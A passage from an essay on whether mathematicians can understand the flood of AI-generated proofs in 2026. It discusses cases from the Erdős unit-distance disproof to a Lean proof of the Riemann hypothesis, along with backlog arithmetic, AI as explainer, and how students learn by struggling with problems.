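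The three parts have since separated. The Erdős problems website used to have one or two claimed solutions awaiting assessment at a time, but Tao reported that it had nearly twenty after the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Tao wrote in his August essay that such sites had dozens of AI-generated proofs by then. Many of the proofs had no expert offering to vouch for them, and several of the people who had submitted them said they weren't qualified to do so.

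*A Software Infrastructure Proposal for Mathematical Research with AI Agents* (Cosme Llópez, 2026) reports that 1.4% of new mathematics papers on the preprint server arXiv disclosed a substantial contribution from AI in March, and 14.1% by 20 August. It also gives a small example of the same problem. One of Cosme Llópez's students had formalised some mathematics in Lean for a bachelor's thesis. AI agents then formalised the whole thesis, along with part of a paper by Cosme Llópez, in a couple of nights. By November, neither Cosme Llópez nor the student had checked the results in detail.

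### Why digestion is slow

More computers can speed up the checking of proofs, but people still have to understand them for themselves. Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, argues that nobody understands anything deeply by passively absorbing it, however good the teacher or the book. Readers have to question an argument and reconstruct it for themselves, which is why mathematics courses set problems. A discoverer therefore can't simply hand an idea over, and Cohn thinks a community has to make an enormous effort to master one.

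Cohn's example is the work of a human, Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture. Cohn hasn't studied it but assumes for the sake of argument that it is valid. Even if it is, it has had little of the influence one would hope for, because Mochizuki has not managed to make other mathematicians understand it.

Cohn calls machine proofs cryptic, messy and badly motivated, and says that reading one carefully can be awful. Tao says they can also be too smooth. Human authors tend to leave signs of what they found difficult, such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, which show the reader where to slow down. When he was young, Tao covered a page of a 1991 paper by Jean Bourgain with frustrated notes, and he came to understand how Bourgain thought by struggling through such papers. AI systems remove those signs and seldom mention their false starts. OpenAI partly addressed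 this in August, when it published the model's narration of its thinking with each of its ten results.

Some evidence suggests that machine proofs become less like human ones as the mathematics gets harder. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* compares the earlier results that AI and human proofs cite for the propositions in Euclid's *Elements*. Citations from separate AI runs were nearly twice as similar to one another as to the human citations, and the AI proofs were more likely to diverge from the human ones where the proofs were more complex. But a proof that differs from the human one is not necessarily harder to read, and Euclid's propositions are very different from current research mathematics.

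A human-paced process can still speed up. In *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days*, a personal account, dynomight (2026), a blogger who does mathematics, estimates the gain from AI at about 50%, because AI does some parts of the work in minutes and still does others badly. On this account, the need to understand the mathematics limits how fast people can go, but they could go a lot faster than they do now without dropping out of the process. Four results from 2026 show how much the pace varies.

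### The unit-distance disproof

The Erdős conjecture that OpenAI's model disproved in May says that *n* points in the plane can't have many more than *n* pairs exactly one unit apart. To see what the model found, it helps to know why a square grid can have so many such pairs. Nearly every point in a large grid has 16 others at distance √65, because 65 = 1² + 8² = 4² + 7². You can go 1 across and 8 up, 8 across and 1 up, 4 and 7, or 7 and 4, and you can reverse either direction. If you shrink the grid until √65 becomes 1, nearly every point has 16 neighbours at distance one, compared with four in the original grid. Using 1,105 in place of 65 gives 32. But each increase needs a longer distance on the original grid, and so many more points, which is why the number of neighbours grows more slowly than any fixed power of *n*.

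The grid works because of arithmetic, and the model took that approach further. According to Moradifam's *What Remains Human in Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026), the model used ideas from algebraic number theory, the study of number systems that extend the whole numbers, to build an infinite family of point sets in which the gain does grow at least as fast as a small fixed power of *n*.

The model's proof was an ordinary written argument, and mathematicians absorbed it quickly. Within days, Will Sawin published a refinement with an explicit figure for the number of pairs. The companion paper of remarks shortened the argument, and Panidapu says that it also filled in places that the model had passed over too fast. Levent Alpöge then wrote a one-page disproof. It proves less than the model did, as the documentation of its Lean version, *The uniform-constant Erdős unit-distance conjecture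 is false*, makes clear. Erdős had guessed that the number of pairs never exceeds *n* to the power 1 + *C*/log log *n* for some constant *C*. Alpöge shows that no constant works, but not that the exponent exceeds 1 by at least a fixed positive amount. A complete formal proof of the full result took 1.2 million lines.

The best evidence that people understood the proof is that they built on it. By August OpenAI could list five papers that followed from it. In the most striking, Thomas Bloom, Sawin and two colleagues disproved another conjecture associated with Erdős, the sum-product conjecture, for the real numbers. The conjecture is that no large set of numbers can have both few sums and few products. For example, adding the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4 in pairs, allowing a number to pair with itself, gives only 7 different sums, but multiplying them gives 9 different products. The numbers 1, 2,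 4 and 8 give only 7 products but 10 sums.

Within about three months, people had explained the machine's proof, adapted it and drawn new consequences from it, the three things mathematical understanding is supposed to make possible. Conditions were favourable, because the proof was short enough to read, the problem was famous, and specialists in both fields involved wanted to read it.

### Navier–Stokes with an outside force

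Mathematicians had long asked whether a smooth flow that obeys the Navier–Stokes equations can break down, with some quantity becoming infinite in a finite time. On 3 September 2026, Tao (2026) pointed out that an answer would hardly affect weather forecasting, since engineers and scientists already know what their computer models of fluids can and can't do. But he feared that a mainly AI-generated solution could arrive in a form that "contaminates the problem as a source of further advances".

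OpenAI announced its result five days later, a proof that a smooth flow can break down when a force pushes on the fluid. This settled one version of the problem. The official description, which Charles Fefferman wrote for the Clay Mathematics Institute's million-dollar prize, allows a proof of any one of four statements. Two say that, without an outside force, every smooth flow stays smooth forever, either in infinite space or in a space that repeats like wallpaper. The other two say that in one of these settings some smooth starting flow breaks down, and they allow a smooth force to push on the fluid. OpenAI's result left open the more natural question of whether a fluid can break down when nothing pushes it, which Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster answered in November.

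The September result also caused a dispute over credit. Hours before OpenAI's announcement, Buckmaster and Alpöge, who works for OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, released proofs that several related equations, including Euler's equations for a fluid without internal friction, break down under a smooth force. Both teams had built on a strategy that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa developed. Buckmaster posted about his dealings with OpenAI at the same time (Computational Complexity, *Navier-Stokes and Lean*, 2026). Guillen (2026), in *Happy, those able to know the causes of things*, describes Buckmaster's statements as serious allegations of misconduct.

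Part of the quarrel was about who should explain the proof. Buckmaster said in his statement that OpenAI had offered to let him write the article about its proof, which was more than 100 pages long. On Mastodon, theHigherGeometer (2026) objected that this would either disguise where the proof came from or leave Buckmaster with all the work of making it understandable, which OpenAI's own employees ought to do. The objection is reasonable, because mathematicians who solve a problem normally help others to understand the solution. A company could answer that an expert in the field would explain the proof better than its staff.

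Alpöge and Buckmaster had also used AI heavily, and Tao (2026) wrote that they had spent several weeks turning the AI's arguments into an acceptable form before events forced them to publish early. Buckmaster explained the main ideas to Tao by telephone, and Tao could pass on an outline almost at once. The construction starts with a smooth flow and adds a small, very fine ripple in one place. The flow makes the ripple grow exponentially, while the ripple has hardly any effect on the flow. Just before the breakdown, the ripple takes over and a still finer ripple begins to grow on top of it. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had already used such a scheme with a force that was not perfectly smooth, and the new work made the force smooth.

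One phone call was enough to convey the idea because people had invented most of it and Tao already knew the field. That is encouraging, but it is weak evidence that people can understand proofs that depart from human strategies. The situation is worse for OpenAI's own proof, because its written version doesn't match the one that Lean checked.

By November there were three new AI-assisted results to compare, and Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranked them by how well people had digested them. He put a breakdown of Euler's equations without a force first, which Alpöge, Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu had written up in readable form. The unforced Navier–Stokes result came second. In that work, a computer builds an approximate flow that repeats itself at smaller and smaller scales, and a proof then shows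 that an exact solution lies close to it. The strategy is clear, and specialists had expected something like it to work, but someone still has to write a proper version. He put the Riemann hypothesis last.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

In October AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, on which computer scientists had relied for more than twenty years. The hypothesis concerns a puzzle called 3-SAT. You have a list of conditions, each with three parts, such as "*x* is true, or *y* is true, or *z* is false", and you must choose true or false for every variable so that all the conditions hold. With *n* variables there are 2ⁿ possible choices, which is about a billion for 30 variables. Better methods than trying every choice had reduced the time to roughly 1.31ⁿ. The hypothesis says that such improvements have a limit, because every method takes at least *c*ⁿ time on the hardest puzzles,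 for some fixed number *c* above 1.

OpenAI's refutation shows that there is a method that takes time 2 to the power *o*(*n*), where the exponent grows more slowly than *n*. This does not settle the more famous question of whether P equals NP, because such a method could still be far slower than the ones that count as efficient.

The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis came with a formal proof in Lean. Lance Fortnow reports in his October 2026 post *The Exponential Time Refutation* that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic also published a refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, and said one of its models had found the central algorithm without human input.

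Someone who finds a simpler proof has understood something about the original, unless an AI system did the simplifying, and by October many researchers had access to such systems. Even so, a few days is very fast for such an important result. The proof was probably easy to understand quickly because its core is an algorithm, which readers can try out on a small puzzle, and because thousands of computer scientists already knew 3-SAT well.

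Researchers had shown that many other problems are hard if this hypothesis, or a stronger version of it, is true. Since the stronger version is also false, most of the field's immediate task is to work out which of those results they can still prove by other means. One of the affected papers is about the time a computer needs to find the two points that are furthest apart in a large set. It assumed the stronger version, and it was inspired by the unit-distance disproof, which was also an AI result.

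### The Riemann hypothesis

Nobody has managed anything like this with the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge's announcement of 20 November was a four-page note, and the proof was a Lean archive of 175,187 files. He said written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, which would take more than 34 years to read at 20 pages a day. The proof also covers the generalised hypothesis, which makes the same claim for a family of functions related to the zeta function.

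The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the result in a day and said they looked forward to the work that would "help explain the new ideas in this proof". Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo had a 164-page first version of his guide by the next day. The guide derives the hypothesis from one main inequality, an upper bound on a sum over powers of primes, and works through the simplest case of the construction in full. But the inequality rests on the 13 statements he left unproved, which contain most of the difficulty.

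The formal proof has shrunk much faster than people have come to understand it. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, released a version of about 76,000 lines, less than one two-hundredth of the original 17 million. Rubinstein reports that six different checking programs accepted it. Sernau's team also released a longer edition, of 300,000 lines, that is meant for reading, but even that is Lean code rather than an explanation.

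By the end of November, people had learned mostly which tools the proof uses. On a first look, Tao thought it drew on modern arithmetic geometry and the full power of the Langlands program, a vast web of links between number theory and other parts of mathematics. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio told Quanta Magazine that it uses most of the number theory of the last 50 years. According to Torres, Scott Aaronson expects that distilling its ideas will take years. Pagel thinks the archive almost certainly contains new techniques or new connections between branches of mathematics, but that no one knows where or what they are.

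Ten days is too soon to conclude that people can't understand the proof, since mathematicians often take years to understand a major human proof. They also have help here that they would lack if a machine had worked unsupervised, because Alpöge guided Claude for months and, as Tao notes, there is at least a human author to talk to. But the proof is a clear example of what Tao warned about, since everyone trusts it and nobody can yet explain it.

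### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

All four of these proofs use mathematics that people built. A harder test is whether people can learn something that a machine worked out for itself and that no person knew. *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) reports that Buckmaster called the events of September a "Deep Blue–Kasparov moment", after the 1997 match in which IBM's computer beat the world chess champion. Chess has had superhuman machines for longer than mathematics, and one group of researchers has used chess to run such a test.

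AlphaZero is a chess program from Google DeepMind that learned only by playing against itself. Lisa Schut and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, searched it for ideas that human players lack, and published the result in 2023 as *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*. They compared its internal activity on its preferred line of play with its activity on worse lines it rejected, and extracted "concepts" from the differences. Each concept is a pattern of activity that marks one kind of good move.

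Most patterns of this sort are useless for teaching, so the researchers kept a concept only if it was both new and teachable. They counted it as new if patterns from AlphaZero's games could account for it much better than patterns from human games. To test whether it was teachable, they trained a weaker version of the program on a few positions that showed the concept strongly, then checked whether this version chose AlphaZero's moves more often in other positions of the same kind.

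Four of the world's leading grandmasters then chose moves without help in positions that illustrated the surviving concepts. Next they saw the same positions with AlphaZero's analysis, which gave lines of moves but no explanation in words. Finally they chose moves in new positions that illustrated the same concepts. All four found AlphaZero's move more often in the new positions than in the first ones, though the gain was slight for some and large for others.

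So people at the very top of a field can pick up at least some knowledge that a machine found without them, and from examples alone. But the study was very small and had no comparison group of grandmasters who practised without AlphaZero's analysis, so ordinary practice, or easier positions in the last stage, could explain part of the gain. The score also measures agreement with AlphaZero, so a player could improve by learning to recognise the sort of move the program plays without knowing why it is good.

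The result is also limited because Schut and colleagues first removed the ideas that were hard to teach. It shows that people can learn some of a machine's ideas, but not that they can learn all of them. This is still useful for mathematics, because no one has to understand every proof, though it is hard to find the ones worth the effort.

### When does a backlog grow?

A calculation with invented figures shows how much depends on choosing which results to digest. Suppose that a field has 40 specialists who each spend two weeks a month digesting new results, or 80 expert-weeks a month in total. If each result takes 20 expert-weeks to digest, counting everyone who reads it, simplifies it or lectures on it, the field can digest four a month. It keeps up if three arrive, but if machines raise the number to ten, six more pile up every month. After a year the backlog is 72 results, which would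 take the specialists 18 months to clear even if no more arrived.

Let λ be the number of results that arrive each month, *w* the expert-weeks each one needs, and *C* the expert-weeks available each month. Whenever λ*w* is greater than *C*, the backlog grows by λ − *C*/*w* results a month.

| Invented case | Results arriving a month | Expert-weeks to digest each | Results digested a month | Backlog after a year |
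|---|---|---|---|---|
| People find the proofs | 3 | 20 | 3 | 0 |
| Machines find them | 10 | 20 | 4 | 72 |
| Digestion takes half as long | 10 | 10 | 8 | 24 |
| Digestion takes 8 weeks | 10 | 8 | 10 | 0 |
| Experts choose what to digest | 10 | 20, plus 1 to screen | 3.5 | 0 |

AI may well help experts understand results faster. But if ten results a month become twenty, even the field that needs only eight weeks for each falls behind by ten a month. A field that can only just keep up can also easily fall behind, because results come in bursts and experts can't save unused time from a quiet month for a busy one.

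In the last row, the experts instead select which results to study. They spend one week on each new result deciding whether it deserves more time, which takes 10 of their 80 weeks. The remaining 70 are enough to digest three or four results properly, and they set the others aside, perhaps for good. No backlog builds up, because nobody has committed to reading everything, and mathematicians have never read everything.

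Selection also stops helping when too many results arrive. If 80 arrive in a month, screening them takes all 80 expert-weeks and leaves no time to digest any. OpenAI's 722 October papers covered many fields, but our 40 specialists would need nine months to screen them all.

One way to raise the limit is to reduce the work of screening. Tao suggests that journals could use AI to flag submissions that lack proper verification, omit credit to earlier work or make no sense as exposition, though he believes journals still need human referees. He also proposes a rule that would reduce the number of submissions: authors should publish a result only if they can give a clear, expert-level talk on it. Whoever produces a proof would then have to do the first part of the work of understanding it. The rule would also have kept the Riemann proof out of print in November, which some of the people now working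 through it would surely have found absurd.

Mathematicians can also choose one result and study it together. A proof in October showed that Landau–Siegel zeros, a troublesome kind of exception to the generalised Riemann hypothesis, do not exist. In *An experimental AI-math challenge*, Tao (2026) then invited people to use AI to try the argument on a related and much older problem, whether a certain list of nine numbers has a tenth member. Number theorists had shown decades ago that it doesn't, but a question with a known answer is a good place to see how a new argument works. Tao wanted to use AI to improve people's understanding instead of replacing it.

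The calculation also treats understanding each result as a separate job, which is probably too pessimistic. If ten proofs use the same new idea, mathematicians who have understood one will find the other nine much easier. The five papers that followed the unit-distance disproof came from people who had understood a single argument. How fast a backlog grows therefore depends on how many different ideas the machines' proofs contain, and nobody has counted them for the October papers.

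## Can AI do the explaining too?

If people have to digest every proof machines produce, mathematics can move only as fast as its experts can read. That work gives human mathematicians a job, but only as long as AI systems can't do it. A system that proves a theorem might also explain the proof to anyone, at any level, and then nobody would have to wait for an expert.

### A textbook for one reader

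In *Thoughts about the Leiden Declaration*, a blog post of 26 July 2026, the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers considers the possibility that AI could do the explaining too. He had attended the workshop that led to the declaration, a statement on AI and mathematics that the International Mathematical Union endorsed. He agreed with most of it but didn't sign, partly because he wasn't sure that mathematicians should fight to keep results in the name of human authors.

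He supposes that AI systems read the literature by themselves, solve many of the problems they find there and formalise the solutions, so that nobody seriously doubts them. Something valuable could still be missing, because the proofs might be badly written and hard to follow. So he also supposes that anyone can ask a language model to explain the ideas, in as much or as little detail as they want, and that it does this very well. He thought this was not very hypothetical, since models were often pretty good at explaining already.

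Gowers then asks whether people should resist such a future. The obvious objection is that it would take much of the fun out of mathematics. He has enjoyed that fun for forty years and would be sad to lose it, but he distrusts the objection because accepting it would mean that everyone does mathematics the slow way for the pleasure of a tiny fraction of the world's population.

His main worry is that people would stop putting in the years it takes to become an expert, and that mathematical culture would die out as a result. He suggests that future mathematicians could pick out the best of a vast amount of machine-made mathematics and write books about it for one another. He then asks why "ChatGPT 8.2" shouldn't have a short chat with you about your background and tastes and write "the ideal textbook just for you". He expects people to stay better at this kind of selection for a little while,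 but he can't see why it should be a fundamentally human ability.

The argument is hard to answer because it is consistent with most of what mathematicians say about understanding. Thurston measured progress by whether people understand mathematics and think about it more clearly, and someone who had read the ideal textbook would do both. Anyone who agrees with Thurston but rejects the argument has to show either that no machine could write such a book or that its readers would still lack something.

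### An accident of history?

Hadari and Koberda (2026), in *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI*, argue that human participation in mathematics could have turned out differently. They say people came to equate doing mathematics with producing new theorems because only people could produce them, and because jobs, money and prestige went to those who did. If AI had been much harder to build, this would have gone on for far longer. In another possible history, machines took over while people barely took part.

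They don't expect machines to stop at proving theorems either. They separate the production of mathematical knowledge from three other activities. "Understanding" is the grasp of how a body of ideas fits together. "Making sense" is the slower work of fitting whole theories into mathematics and revising mathematics to accommodate them. "Figuring out" is finding the concepts that make a confused situation intelligible. So far, they think, AI has done much better at producing knowledge than at the other three, and they repeat a criticism of OpenAI's October release: "Where are the conjectures?" But they see no reason in principle why AI shouldn't come to lead in all four.

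The history shows that a human monopoly can end, but we can't learn from it whether machines will explain well enough to end the one on explanation. Hadari and Koberda still defend human mathematics on other grounds, chiefly a duty to future generations.

Jeremy Avigad makes a more optimistic case for AI in his September 2026 essay, *What is mathematics now, and what should it be?* He argues that mathematicians who take charge of AI can use it to see more, not that machines can replace human explainers. He complains that companies have spent billions on getting language models to prove theorems, and far less on using AI to find patterns in mathematical data, search for interesting objects or give people new ways to work with mathematics. He thinks it is a mistake to see mathematicians as competing with AI, and compares them to drivers, who aren't trying to outrun their cars.

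Avigad also recalls how bitterly some mathematicians resisted abstract methods. In 1964 the number theorist Carl Ludwig Siegel complained that a book by Serge Lang had made Siegel's own contributions "unintelligible", and he compared Lang to a pig loose in a beautiful garden. Those methods are now standard, so we should be careful about calling any new way of presenting mathematics impossible to learn from.

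Part of the appeal of mathematics is that scientists and engineers use it to understand what they are doing. If they turn to AI for that instead, Avigad writes, mathematics will lose a substantial part of its legitimacy. An AI system that explains things well would give them a good reason to do so.

### What researchers have measured

Hadari and Koberda write that mathematicians already report that chatbots sometimes explain papers better than the papers' authors do. Gowers has remarked that models are often pretty good at explaining. This evidence is testimony, and no published trial seems to have given research mathematicians the same result explained by its author and by an AI system, then tested what they had learned. Other testimony is less favorable. *Almost all primes are partially regular* (2026) reports that the Lean proofs its AI system found didn't resemble the paper's own account,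 and that people had to digest the code and reconstruct its ideas before they could write that account.

The best data on research mathematics come from First Proof, a project that tests AI on problems whose solutions the contributors have kept private. For *First Proof Second Batch* (2026), the organisers gave ten such problems to four AI systems, and about 30 experts refereed the 39 solutions double-blind. Tao notes that seven of the problems received at least one passing solution. But the referees repeatedly found that the solutions went through routine steps in meticulous detail and glossed over the hardest ones, which are usually where a reader needs help. Sometimes the solutions appealed to "standard arguments" at those steps, or cited a paper that didn't contain the claimed result.

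Tao calls AI's record on exposition "decidedly mixed." He says the spelling and grammar are close to flawless, but the text often dwells on trivial points and rushes through or even obscures what is new. It also tends to lack an overview that would help readers decide whether to keep reading, and to leave out how the result relates to earlier work.

First Proof marked exposition separately in its next round, released on 14 October. Thirty experts scored anonymous solutions to ten new problems for correctness, exposition and attribution. A blank solution scored zero for correctness and a wrong one could score below zero, to account for the time readers lose on a bad proof. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that each of the five systems had one attempt and 24 hours. The best, ProofCouncil, passed on nine problems, and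 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed on seven. Yet ProofCouncil received full marks for exposition on only four, according to *From Solvers to Research* (2026). The round didn't include human authors, some of whom would surely have lost marks for clarity too.

There is some reason to expect AI explanations to improve. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) rated machine proofs on five measurable qualities, including how concise they were and how much heavy computation they used, and found that the most accurate models also rated highest on four of them. However, a concise proof can still skip the hard step.

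AI systems have made comparable mistakes when answering questions about research papers in other fields. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), experts complained that answers were wordy, used wrong symbols that made equations incorrect, and missed the bigger picture. When asked about the design of a set of microphones, the system answered that the paper didn't explicitly state it, although the paper's whole purpose was to explain that design.

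Studies that test readers rather than just texts have used much easier mathematics. One example is the theorem that *x*² − 1 is never prime when *x* is a whole number above 2. It holds because *x*² − 1 equals (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1), and both factors are then greater than 1. *Explorable Proofs* (Kambhamettu, Crichton and colleagues, 2026) used AI to translate proofs like this into Lean and link each written step to its formal version. A reader can set *x* to 5 and see the proof worked through for 24, which is 4 × 6. If the reader sets *x* to 2, the result is 3, which is prime, and the page marks the step that fails.

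In a trial with 16 people, readers with these linked proofs gave more correct and more detailed answers than readers with the written proof and a chatbot. The trial was small, and the tool handles only the kind of proof taught in a first course. The result also counts against chatbots more than against AI, since AI had built the linked proofs. Kambhamettu and colleagues mention an earlier tool, e-Proofs, that students liked but that did not measurably improve their comprehension. This is a reason to be cautious about self-reports such as those in *Generative AI alone may not be enough* (2025), where 13 students said an AI tutor had helped them understand their course and five noticed no difference.

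The result that best supports the challenge comes from primary-school arithmetic. Experts often can't put into words what they do, which is one of the main reasons for thinking that learners need to spend time with them. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model could describe what experts do for them. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, read conversations in which expert tutors responded to children's mistakes, and wrote guidance based on their responses. The researchers then divided 456 people with no experience of tutoring mathematics into five groups. Two groups received versions of this guidance, one received guidance that GPT-4o had written without seeing the conversations, one received advice that expert tutors had given in interviews, and one received none.

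Each person then wrote replies to pupils' mistakes on sums such as 6 × 9 + 2. The novices who had guidance drawn from the conversations came closer to the experts' standard than those who had the experts' own advice. GPT-4o also scored the replies, which is a weakness, although the researchers compared a sample of its scores with experienced tutors' ratings. Research mathematics is much more advanced than these sums. The model also needed a record of experts at work, so the study shows that AI can pass on expertise people already have, but not that it could replace the people who develop it.

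### Readers who can follow

A simplified explanation of a theorem often conveys what it says but not why it is true. A good writer can tell a twelve-year-old that the Riemann hypothesis limits how unevenly the primes are spread, but to see why it is true, a reader needs much of the number theory that a proof would use. A textbook that taught all of it, starting from school algebra, would take years to work through, however well a machine wrote it, because readers still have to reconstruct each argument for themselves. Explanations made to order therefore save the most time for people who already know a lot, such as an expert who can take in the outline of a new proof over the telephone.

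Hadari and Koberda consider an extreme case, in which some results are beyond anyone's comprehension even with a superintelligent machine to explain them. This might happen because people have limited time, while the chains of ideas that lead to new results may keep getting longer.

The ideal textbook needs readers who have prepared for it. This is a better argument for studying mathematics than for having mathematicians do the explaining, since a machine could also prepare them. But the machine can't supply students who want to spend years on mathematics.

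### Private books and a common subject

Gowers thinks that if everyone learned from their own personalised book, people would lose mathematics as a collective endeavour, including the pleasure of discussing it. He says a benign AI could restore some of this by deliberately teaching many people the same topics, though a system capable of that kind of social engineering would raise safety issues of its own.

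Readers could do much of this sharing without any social engineering. They could agree to ask for the same book, as a class does now, or publish the explanations that helped them most, as Rubinstein did with his guide to the Riemann proof. People also don't need identical explanations to talk about mathematics. Students who preferred different ways of thinking about the derivative from Thurston's list could still discuss it, probably more usefully than if they all thought of it the same way.

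The objection has more force for the subject as a whole. A person can understand a proof alone, but deciding which results are central to a field, or which definitions to replace, requires people who can argue in shared terms. Hadari and Koberda give this ability to understand one another as one of their reasons for keeping human mathematics. A thousand people could each understand a new theorem from a private textbook without changing what mathematicians teach or which questions they ask next. Tao makes the related point that authors can encourage a community to accept a result by writing well, but neither they nor their tools can accept it on the community's behalf.

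*Navigating the AI crisis* (2026), a guide for mathematics students, goes further and claims that AI can assert new truths while contributing almost nothing to collective understanding. The unit-distance disproof is a counterexample to the strong version of this claim, since mathematicians learned enough from it to write several further papers. But people simplified and explained that proof, and people learn by explaining. In *Banach lattices and phase retrieval* (2026), a case study of AI in research, one of the researchers found a new mechanism behind a recent proof of theirs while preparing a talk about it. This one case doesn't show how often that happens, though most teachers have probably had a similar experience. If machines gave all the talks, people would learn less because they wouldn't prepare them.

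### Noticing a bad explanation

Many people explain Euclid's theorem by saying that if you multiply the primes up to some point and add one, you get a new prime. The theorem is true, but this explanation is wrong. Stopping at 2, 3, 5, 7 or 11 gives 3, 7, 31, 211 or 2,311, which are all prime, but stopping at 13 gives 30,031, which is 59 × 509. The explanation reads well, and someone who tests only the first five cases won't find the error. Lean wouldn't help, because it doesn't check prose. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) distinguishes five jobs that a journal's referees do, including checking that a paper is correct and judging whether its exposition is adequate, and concludes that a proof assistant does only one of them and part of another.

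Fluent writing makes such faults harder to see. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which introduces a family of open-source models and a test of how well models find errors in mathematics papers, notes that language models rarely make surface mistakes. A paper can therefore read well but contain a fundamental flaw that takes an expert a long time to find.

Readers may also be satisfied too easily. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) found that AI-written explanations of charts about machine-learning models raised people's ratings of their own understanding by 0.35 points on a five-point scale, and their trust by 0.26 points. Their trust appeared to rise because they felt they had understood. The study was not about mathematics and measured only what people felt, but a wrong explanation can also make readers feel they understand.

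Perhaps other AI systems could find the errors. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) turned First Proof's referee reports into a test for AI checkers. It excluded one especially unreliable system and all the solutions on which the referees disagreed, which left 24 distinct errors and only three correct solutions. An AI checker that could find errors like these would take over much of the experts' work, as the AI-assisted reading of Masullo's draft suggests.

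Shallow explanations are harder to catch because they may contain nothing false. The expert who knew what the microphone paper was for could tell that the system had missed the point, but a newcomer might have believed that the paper didn't describe the design. This is a reason to keep some people who know enough to disagree with a machine. Perhaps not very many are needed, and they wouldn't have to be better than the machine at proving theorems. Hadari and Koberda add that a community that depends entirely on systems it can't question, scrutinise or replace has lost some of its intellectual autonomy, even if those systems are extremely reliable.

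### Hearing it from a person

Other mathematicians reject the terms of the thought experiment. In Silicon Reckoner's *Mathematics is not rational, really!*, Michael Harris replies to Gowers that "mathematics without mathematicians" is a political vision, which people are free to refuse. He openly presupposes that mathematics is a human practice. He thinks an author must intend to be one, so if falling blocks happened to spell out a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, they would not be its author. *Navigating the AI crisis* similarly compares mathematics to dancing and making music, which people took up without first deciding that they were worth doing.

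These are good reasons for people to go on doing mathematics, but they don't show that anyone would learn less from a machine's textbook. The proof that the blocks spelled out would be as sound as any other, and a reader could learn from it.

Hadari and Koberda give a more specific reason for caring who wrote something. In late September a journal asked one of them for a brief opinion on a paper by a prominent mathematician, and while reading it, he began to suspect that AI had written all of it. This made him uneasy, even though the paper disclosed some help from AI and he didn't feel deceived or think the results were wrong. He had long taken a mathematical paper as a declaration that someone had investigated a question and found it worth other people's attention.

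A mathematician who spends two years writing a book about one corner of the subject gives readers some reason to think that the corner deserves their time, because two years is a lot of time to give up. A machine-written textbook, however good, would lack that recommendation, since a machine could write an equally clear book about every corner in a night. Readers would have to find some other way to choose. But a human author's choice helps readers only if they can tell that a person did the work, and vague disclosures like the one in that paper make it hard to tell.

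## Can people become experts if machines solve the problems?

Even a perfect machine-written textbook needs readers who can follow it, and mathematicians learn to follow hard arguments by solving problems for years. Students start with exercises whose answers the teacher already knows. For a doctoral student, the supervisor looks for an unsolved thesis problem that can probably be solved with the methods the student is learning, so that a few years of work on it will teach the student to use them. After the doctorate, mathematicians choose open problems for themselves, and nobody can tell them whether an answer is within reach.

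AI systems can now solve nearly all mathematics exercises and some thesis problems. People can still work on these problems, so the effect on expertise depends on how much of an expert's ability comes from solving problems and how much from knowing the solutions.

### What the struggle is supposed to do

In *Statement on AI usage for PhD students*, Rivera (2026) tells the students he supervises at Purdue University that mathematical maturity comes from struggling with problems alone, putting up with confusion and going down dead ends. He thinks they lose something essential with every shortcut they take.

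A well-known puzzle illustrates his point. If two opposite corners are removed from a chessboard, the other 62 squares can't be covered with 31 dominoes that each cover two neighbouring squares. Every domino covers one black square and one white one, but opposite corners have the same colour, so 32 squares of one colour remain and only 30 of the other. This explanation takes ten seconds to read. Someone who tries to lay the dominoes first will fail several times, and may notice that the two squares left over always have the same colour.

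A 10 by 10 board also can't be covered with strips of four squares. The chessboard colouring doesn't prove this, because each strip covers two black and two white squares and the board has 50 of each. Four colours in repeating diagonal stripes do prove it, because each strip covers one square of each colour, while the board has 26 squares of one colour and 24 of another. Someone who knows why the chessboard colouring worked on the earlier problem has a fair chance of finding the four-colour one, but someone who only remembers being told to colour the board like a chessboard does not.

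Psychologists and teachers have proposed several reasons why the first person does better. One is retrieval, which means recalling an idea instead of looking it up. Education researchers count practice tests and practice spread over time among the most effective ways to learn. AI can help with retrieval if it asks the questions. In *Enhancing Student Learning with LLM-Generated Retrieval Practice Questions (2025)*, university students who practised on multiple-choice questions written by a language model scored 89% on quizzes, while a comparison group scored 73%.

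Another proposed reason that people learn from solving problems themselves is that they find and fix their own mistakes. The last proposed reason, that they learn from dead ends, is harder to test. Someone who has tried five approaches to a problem has a feel for which ideas fail and how early the signs appear. A reader can't get that feel from a finished solution, which shows only the approach that worked. Researchers have good evidence about retrieval (recalling ideas from memory), some about errors, and almost none about dead ends, which probably matter most in research.

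### Giving answers and giving hints

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues compared AI that gives answers with AI that withholds them in a trial of nearly a thousand pupils in mathematics lessons at a Turkish high school (*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, 2024; published in PNAS in 2025). There were four 90-minute sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. In each session, pupils worked on practice problems and then sat an exam on their own, without notes or computers.

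During the practice, one group had only textbooks and notes. A second group also had a program much like ordinary ChatGPT, built on OpenAI's GPT-4. A third had a GPT-4 tutor with instructions, written with teachers' help, to protect the pupils' learning, mainly by giving hints.

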